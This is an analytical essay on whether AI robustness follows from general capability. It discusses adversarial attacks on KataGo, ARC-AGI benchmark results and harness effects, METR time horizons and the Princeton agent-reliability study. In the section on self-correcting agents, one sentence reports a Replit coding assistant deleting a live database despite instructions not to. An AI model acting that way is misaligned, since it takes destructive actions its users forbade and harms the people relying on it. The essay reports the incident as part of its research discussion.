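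The mixed network was also better at ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board. When the researchers trained a small addition to each network to predict whether the chased stones would escape, it was 80.01% accurate with the mixed network and 59.15% accurate with the ordinary one. One design change helped with two different patterns, which looks more like a general improvement than a fix for one pattern. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network. KataGo also did well against old adversaries after its repairs, so the mixed network's results don't show that it has learned the concept of a ring.

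The Go studies partly support Kohli. Searching for failures revealed a gap in what KataGo had learned that years of use by professionals and enthusiasts had missed. But repairing those failures mostly didn't supply the missing concept, as the sceptics would expect. The studies also challenge the view that robustness follows from greater capability, since KataGo was already far better than any person. A defender of that view can answer that KataGo became stronger without becoming more general. Variety made CLIP robust, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo had too little of it because it played only against itself.

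### Puzzles that vary one concept

An adversary may discover by chance that a Go program lacks a concept. Some researchers instead design tests around particular concepts, starting from Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

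Solving one ARC puzzle is weak evidence of understanding the concept behind it. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) examined the program that had come second in a public ARC competition. The program had solved one puzzle whose rule was roughly "take the colour of the top stripe" and another whose rule was "move everything to the red boundary". The researchers wrote new puzzles that used the same ideas in different ways. With three guesses per puzzle, the program solved 29% of the variations on top and bottom and 8% of those on boundaries, compared with 19% of the original test set. A person who understood "boundary" well enough to solve the original puzzle would probably solve most of the variations.

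*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) turned this method into a full test, in which each group of puzzles varies a single concept. People generalised well across the variations. Programs written for ARC and the general-purpose language models of the time did much worse.

Grouping the puzzles by concept gives information that an average score doesn't. Suppose a test has ten concepts with ten puzzles each. One program solves every puzzle for five concepts and none for the others, and a second solves five puzzles for every concept. Both score 50%. The first program plausibly has five of the concepts, while the second may have none and rely on tricks that work on half the puzzles.

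A program can get every answer right using the wrong rule. In the stripe puzzle, it could always copy the colour of the top left square, which would work as long as the top stripe began there. Asking a language model to state its rule could reveal this, and so could testing it on a grid with a blank margin above the stripes. The grid is the safer check, because a model can produce a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it got the answer. The stated rule is still useful, since it suggests which grid to try.

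### From under 1% to 99.9%

The ConceptARC results date from 2023, and newer models now solve almost all ARC puzzles of the original kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small games in place of fixed grids. The player receives no instructions and has to explore, find out what the goal is and plan how to reach it. People solved every game. The score for each level depends on how efficiently the AI plays:

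$$\text{score}=\min\left(1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

An AI scores 25% on a level if it needs twice as many actions as the human standard, and 1% if it needs ten times as many. A low score can mean that a model solved a level slowly, so these percentages aren't the share of games solved.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its release was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports later scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both records.

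The two results come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness.

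The 62.7% is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 took the test under similar conditions. TNW warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, two scores that came from different harnesses. The 99.9% may be more informative for comparing Astra with people. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play worse, and we wouldn't conclude that they lacked the concepts.

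A harness can also do the work that the model is supposed to do. In tests with Duke University, an older model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that was a collection of fixes people had designed for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test, but accepts general settings available to every customer. The Provider Adapter counts as a general setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much such settings can affect scores. In one game where no leading model had officially got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense earlier material.

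### What produced the gains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large and varied body of data), reinforcement learning and alignment. That description is too broad to isolate a cause, but it fits Kohli's view less well than the view that general progress brings new abilities. Nothing in it suggests that research on withstanding attacks or small changes to the input produced the result.

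Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company may also have trained the model on similar games. Anthropic could have had people label useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries, then rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself. This is speculation, because Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement. If it is true, the gains came partly from practice at recovering from failure, which is hard to classify as either general training or robustness work.

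Guanghan Ning found that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game built from common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Chollet's argument that training can produce skill at a task without general ability would also predict this pattern.

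We can't assume the same is true of Astra. ARC Prize found that Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even AI systems that succeeded would need far more exploration than people. Trying moves until something worked would not have produced such short solutions.

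Astra's notes also look like the work of a system that has grasped the rules. For each game, it invented a compact notation for where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned. In another setup, where it could write and run code, it built a program to solve a maze, then added rules for fighting guards and predicting moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This closely resembles the abstract variables and updated internal model that Marcus said robust intelligence would need.

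Sceptics can no longer say that current systems fail at this kind of unfamiliar abstract task, which ordinary people find easy. The textbook claim that scaling has brought no progress on such weaknesses also looks badly out of date, though reinforcement learning and better use of memory may have contributed as much as scale. The sceptics' central argument survives, because it was about what success at a task can prove. ARC Prize measures how much experience Astra needed within a game but not how much relevant experience it had in training, and a person and a model can learn a game in the same number of moves after very different preparation.

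ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. The designers also chose the games in advance, so Astra didn't face an opponent searching for its weak points. The Go studies suggest that this is another limit, because KataGo's record looked almost perfect too until Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent.

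### Right answers from a disordered network

Another reason for doubt is that two systems can give the same answers while organising knowledge very differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, which is that the usual way of training neural networks tends to fracture what should be a single piece of knowledge into separate, redundant pieces. These pieces also tend to become entangled with others, so that abilities that should be independent affect each other.

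In Marcus's copying task, a network with separate weights for each position can learn to copy all five binary digits, but it learns the same rule five times. A convolutional network learns the rule once because it uses the same weights at every position. The two networks give identical answers on all 32 possible five-digit inputs and differ only when the input has a sixth digit.

Entanglement is easiest to see with two digits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One network stores them separately as $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=x_2$ and then copies them to its outputs. Another stores their sum and difference:

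$$h_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad h_2=x_1-x_2,$$

and recovers the digits with

$$y_1=\tfrac12(h_1+h_2),\qquad y_2=\tfrac12(h_1-h_2).$$

Both networks copy every pair of digits perfectly. But adding 1 to $h_1$ changes only the first output of the first network, by 1, while it changes both outputs of the second network by a half. An engineer who changed $h_1$ alone to adjust how the second network handles the first digit would therefore affect the other digit too. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent under ordinary observations and still respond differently to an intervention.

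If Kumar and colleagues are right, a system could score well and still have a problem that appears later, when it has to learn something new or combine what it knows in an unfamiliar way. KataGo fits their hypothesis, since it seems to have learned about different kinds of ring separately. But its failures have other possible explanations, including a lack of examples, so they aren't strong evidence that its knowledge is fractured.

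Kumar and colleagues argue against what they call representational optimism, the belief that networks' internal representations improve as the networks grow. An optimist could reply that fractured representations result from small networks or narrow data. The work on abstract rules by Yang and colleagues and by Li and Webb gives this reply some support, since it shows that ordinary training can produce orderly representations, especially from varied data. But it doesn't refute a claim about what such training *tends* to produce, and researchers who look for an orderly mechanism may miss others nearby that are less orderly.

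A different objection is that internal order shouldn't matter if the behaviour is right. This is convincing when the system gives the right answer to every input it could receive, as with the 32 binary numbers. It is much less convincing for an open-ended system, because nobody can test all its possible inputs and its developers will probably keep changing it. Disorder also comes in degrees, so a network could be somewhat fractured and still have a usable concept. People may not store each concept in one neat place either.

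### Telling a concept from a collection of fixes

The best evidence would be that fixing some cases also fixes others that nobody trained the system on. Go makes this possible to measure. If rings differed in only eight ways, with two possibilities for each, there would be $2^8=256$ kinds. Researchers could train KataGo on 20 of them and test it on the other 236. If training lowers the error rate on the trained kinds from $e_0$ to $e_1$, and on the untrained kinds from $u_0$ to $u_1$, then the share of the improvement that carries over is

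$$T=\frac{u_0-u_1}{e_0-e_1}.$$

Suppose the error falls from 80% to 5% on the trained kinds and from 80% to 65% on the others. Then $T$ is $15/75$, or 0.2, and most of the improvement has not carried over to the other kinds. A system that had learned the concept would have a $T$ close to 1, even for rings that looked very different from the training examples. It would also need fewer and fewer examples to learn each new kind, whereas a collection of fixes would need roughly as many for the hundredth kind as for the first.

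The researchers should then train a fresh adversary against the improved program. If the adversary could win only without using rings, that would be good evidence that the program had learned the concept, though it might still have other weaknesses. They should also add or remove the stone that completes a ring, to check that the program's judgement changes when the right answer does and otherwise stays the same. Looking inside the network could add evidence. If altering one small set of signals changed the program's judgement of every kind of ring in the same way, its knowledge would probably not be fractured.

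Much the same test would work for models like Astra. Someone outside the company could take a game that the model has mastered and secretly change one rule. For example, guards might move every second turn, or a wall might give way after three pushes. A model that understood the game should detect that its predictions had failed, revise that rule and keep everything else it had learned. One that relied on familiarity with the genre would be more likely to start over or keep playing by the old rule. The testers would have to keep the altered games private, because passing would be much weaker evidence of understanding once developers could train on them.

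## Whether reliability is part of an agent's general ability

A system can have a concept and still sometimes misapply it. A conductor who understands addition can lose count of the passengers on a busy bus. As in Kohli's seatbelt analogy, a small risk of miscounting at each stop adds up over a day.

Most of the work people would want from a general AI takes many steps, so a system that makes mistakes too often can't do it, however much it understands. Reliability therefore seems to be part of general ability. But this argument depends on how agents fail, because an agent that makes random mistakes needs a different remedy from one that reaches a step it can't do.

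### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$, so the number of steps it can complete with success rate $s$ is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. Its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, but it could complete tasks ten times as long.

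*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. Raising single-step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a model can complete from 64 steps to 128, and raising it to 99.7% doubles the length again to 256, so task length keeps doubling even as the gains in single-step accuracy shrink.

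Their experiment, much like counting passengers, had language models keep a running total. The models were given a list that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and in each turn they received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often.

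Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the errors weren't independent. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of its answers were wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Much larger models handled a long record well if it was correct, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a record full of mistakes may lead it to make more.

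Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also do far more in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. Under the formula, that means about one error in 10,000 steps, one in 2,000 and one in 540. Newer models have since replaced all three.

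These failures don't fit Kohli's argument very well. He expected unreliability to reveal something the system hadn't learned, but nearly all these models could look up a number and add it. The remedies fit the view that general progress brings robustness. Larger models went longer before failing, and reasoning, which developers had introduced to make models better at hard problems, removed the self-conditioning. Asking a model to check its own answers, a more direct attempt at reliability, didn't fully solve the problem.

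### Agents that correct themselves

One objection to the formula is that a mistake needn't ruin the task. Programmers often make mistakes and still finish their programs, because they notice and fix most of them. Sinha and colleagues accept this, but their measure leaves out self-correction, which they consider a promising way to make longer tasks possible when mistakes are easy to undo.

An agent that makes mistakes can still be reliable over a whole task if it corrects enough of them. If it repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes before they do any harm, its chance of ruining the task at each step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-c)$. An agent that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine out of ten mistakes can therefore handle tasks as long as one that is right 99.9% of the time and repairs none.

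To repair a mistake, an agent has to notice it, which requires some idea of what the result should look like. A conductor whose count comes to minus three passengers knows the count is wrong, but probably wouldn't notice if it were off by two. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read failed attempts by an older and a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. Agents still struggled without clear feedback.

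An agent also has to get some actions right the first time, because mistakes in them are hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

### Testing the formula on longer tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how AI agents cope with longer work. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the results,

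$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. The 50% time horizon is $h$, the length at which the curve passes through one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person, so the risk compounds as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, and it should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon ($\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8$), whatever the size of the risk.

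The measured ratios are larger. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 later had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. For Claude Opus 4.6, the first estimates on a newer set of tasks, in February 2026, were about 14.5 hours and just over one hour, a ratio of nearly 14.

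These estimates are rough. The following month, METR corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its published horizons. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and couldn't rule out their being 50% longer. Capping the length of tasks at eight hours would shorten the 50% horizons by 10–15%. But even with the most generous of these corrections, Opus 4.5's ratio is about 6, so the simple formula is probably wrong for the newer models.

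### Two explanations for the gap

One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that hasn't failed in the first half-hour has understood the problem. Ord came to accept this view in February 2026.

The other is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose 60% of tasks are of a kind the agent handles well, with a half-life of 20 hours, and 40% are of a kind it handles badly, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Within each kind the risk is constant, exactly as Ord first proposed. The overall success rate is

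$$S(t)=0.6\times2^{-t/20}+0.4\times2^{-t/0.5},$$

with $t$ in hours. It falls to 80% at 28 minutes and to 50% at about 5 hours 17 minutes. The ratio is about 11, much like that of Opus 4.5. The agent fails early on the tasks it handles badly, and the tasks that remain in play are mostly ones it handles well.

Task length can be a poor guide to difficulty in real results too. In the online discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, one commenter pointed out that some models had done better on tasks of 8–16 hours than on tasks of 2–4 hours. If difficulty came only from risk that accumulates steadily over a task, models would do worse on the longer tasks.

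The explanation affects how we read the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues took the gap to suggest that models which sometimes succeed at difficult tasks still "cannot reliably perform tasks of moderate length". The gap could mean that a model fails one half-hour task in five at random, or that it does four out of five such tasks perfectly every time and never manages the fifth. In the second case, the model is reliable at the tasks it can do but lacks the ability to do the fifth.

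METR's results for GPT-5 lie in between. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What repeated runs add

Zhao (2026) shows mathematically in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that running each task once can't distinguish between the two explanations. Any METR curve whose 50% horizon is at least four times its 80% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk of failure, or from tasks in which that risk rises as the agent works.

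Repeated runs show whether an agent keeps succeeding on the same tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time overall. If every task were a coin toss, two runs of a task would both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always passed half the tasks and always failed the rest, the figure would be 50%. For GPT-5 on the tasks just described, the figure would be about 42% if the mixed third behaved like coin tosses.

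Zhao makes this precise with a model in which each task has its own level of difficulty and the accumulated risk grows as $t^k$. If $k$ is 1, the risk is constant, and if $k$ is greater than 1, it rises during the task. The chance that two runs of a task both succeed is then

$$S_2(t)=S\big(2^{1/k}\,t\big).$$

If an agent's risk of failure is constant over time, it is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. By the same reasoning, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon.

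Real agents are more consistent than they would be if their runs were independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the time horizon for four successes in a row was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon for a single success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task could therefore be expected to have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row on a task of about an hour and forty minutes. Zhao also cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

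In Zhao's analysis, no model's results clearly showed the falling risk that Ord now favours. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that risk rises during the task. In the newer data, this finding disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. We would expect self-conditioning to produce a rising risk, but the same results could arise if a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a person. We can't tell these explanations apart using METR's data, because it never includes the same task at several lengths. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI tools did much of the mathematical work.

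Much of the apparent unreliability on METR's tasks is probably a stable difference between tasks an agent can do and tasks it can't. This weakens the argument that compounding errors make reliability the main obstacle to general ability, at least in well-specified software work. Reliability is still an obstacle, though, since GPT-5 had mixed results on a third of the tasks near its horizon.

### Whether the two horizons grow together

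If general progress brings reliability, the 80% horizon, the length of task a model can complete four times out of five, should grow along with the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that from 2019 to early 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204. This is some of the clearest evidence that more capable models are more dependable on tasks of a fixed length. But the ratio between the two horizons barely changed, so newer models were no more dependable relative to the length of task they could complete half the time. The ratios for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest that the gap has since widened.

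Much less is known about higher success rates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, but its length is hard to estimate. If Opus 4.5 had a constant risk of failure throughout a task, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's fitted curve, extended to 99%, gives about 7 seconds. Neither estimate is very reliable, but the difference shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance when near-certainty is required.

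The horizons have kept growing. METR warns on its page that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had been using. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update published for METR in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

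Progress on work that a computer can't easily check has been weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These look like failures of judgment, and making a model more consistent wouldn't help much if the evaluations it typically produces are useless.

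It is also unclear how far METR's results carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares projections from METR's chart with OpenAI's records of how its own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. Naam attributes this to real work being messier than test tasks, which have to be clear-cut enough for a computer to mark. If so, models are becoming dependable fastest in the conditions where developers can most easily train and test them, as the sceptics would expect.

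### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In the second, τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, answering travellers and changing their bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

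Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the data format and asked the agents how confident they were. They used the results to calculate twelve scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Outcome consistency is the $(2p-1)^2$ score from the bus depot example, where $p$ is now the success rate on a whole task instead of one step. An agent with 60% accuracy scores 1 if it always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks, but only 0.04 if it has a 60% chance of success on every task. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours would score at least 0.67, because it was perfectly consistent on two-thirds of them. Five runs are few for this measure, because a task that an agent has a 50% chance of passing should score 0 but would get 0.2 on average.

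Over two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

Results differed considerably between components. Nearly all the models coped well with broken tools and rearranged data, but many still did worse when an instruction was reworded, the weakness Hassabis complained about. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

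Robustness, safety and the accuracy of confidence estimates generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can approach a problem in more ways and so varies more from run to run.

That finding is weaker evidence against the larger models than it seems, because consistent failure also raises the score. A small model that always solves two tasks out of ten and never solves the others would score 1. A larger model that always solves four, solves another four 80% of the time and never solves the last two would score only 0.74, even though it may be completely reliable on everything the small model can do. To compare their reliability on tasks they can do, we would have to leave out the tasks each model always fails, or compare the models on tasks that both can solve at least sometimes.

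The researchers list several limitations. The two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and each set used only one program to connect the model to its tools. A language model judged safety, which introduces errors of its own. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

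### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy is consistent by definition, but think this has little practical importance. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as the agents improve. Until agents are perfect, two agents can have the same accuracy while one fails on a known set of tasks and the other fails unpredictably. A company can work around the first agent's failures much more easily.

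This is a convincing reason to measure reliability, but it doesn't show how to improve it. Someone could accept the argument and still predict that general progress will close the gap within the next few generations of models, without work aimed specifically at reliability. The slow improvement on GAIA is evidence against that prediction, although two years of results on two tests are too little to refute it.

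The researchers also make a claim close to Kohli's. They say that understanding where and why agents fail is necessary for building more capable ones, so measuring reliability should speed up progress. It may well, but their study only evaluated finished models, so it didn't test this.

In answering another objection, they describe how the two goals could conflict. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. They also note that rewarding consistency during training may discourage the exploration through which a model discovers new strategies and learns to generalise. A developer who strongly rewarded consistency could produce an agent that is more dependable but worse at new tasks. Reliability on tasks an agent has already learned and the variety it needs to learn new ones are probably both parts of general ability, and training for one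 could weaken the other.

### Driving and the march of nines

Reliability is nearly the whole problem in building self-driving cars. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's director of AI, described the work as a "march of nines", in which reliability rises from 90% to 99%, then 99.9% and so on.

A driverless bus that handles 1,000 junctions a day and gets 99.9% of them right has about a 37% chance of a day without a mistake. At 99.9999%, it makes a mistake about once every 1,000 days. Under the constant-risk formula, each extra nine of reliability on a task of fixed length requires a half-life ten times as long, or about 3.3 doublings. That would take nearly two years if horizons doubled every seven months, and about one year at the newer rate of 3.6 months. A system that works nine times out of ten in a demonstration can therefore be far from reliable enough for regular service.

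METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in fields other than software, but very different horizons. Self-driving was one of the fields examined. METR warns that the data for many of these fields are less robust than for software.

An hour of driving may not be an hour-long task in the sense that matters for general ability. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems don't build on one another. Driving a bus route is mostly like that, since the driver has to get many short, similar decisions right and what happened at the first junction rarely matters at the fiftieth. The same is true of adding up 2,176 numbers. Long programming tasks are different, because each discovery changes what the programmer should do next. Compounding errors make both kinds of work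 hard, but only the second kind also requires the agent to keep learning.

Engineers can also gain nines of reliability by making the job easier, as Bar-Hillel recommended for translation. They can map the streets in advance, for example, or let the vehicle call a person for help. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes comparisons between its crash rates and those of human drivers. Even if its rate were far below the human one, we couldn't tell from that how much of the difference came from measures like these and how much from a better understanding of roads. To find out whether driving research has contributed to general AI or mainly borrowed from it, we would have to trace particular methods from one field to the other and measure what each added there.

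A more direct test would look at the tasks an agent never solves. Suppose researchers run an agent 20 times on each of 100 unfamiliar tasks. It always solves 40 of them, sometimes solves 30 and never solves 30. They then use other tasks to train it to be more consistent, and give an identical copy the same amount of ordinary training. If the first agent now always solves 70 tasks and still never solves the other 30, it is a much better product with the same range of abilities. If it starts solving more of those 30 than the copy does, it has learned something general from the reliability training. If the number of tasks the copy solves only sometimes falls just as much as the first agent's, consistency is a by-product of ordinary training.

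An agent that succeeds at a task one time in a hundred would usually fail all twenty runs, so the researchers would need to run the tasks that seem impossible many more times. They would also need to choose tasks that differ enough from the training. If an agent was trained to drive a bus more dependably, for example, the unfamiliar tasks should include some that don't involve roads, such as docking a ferry.
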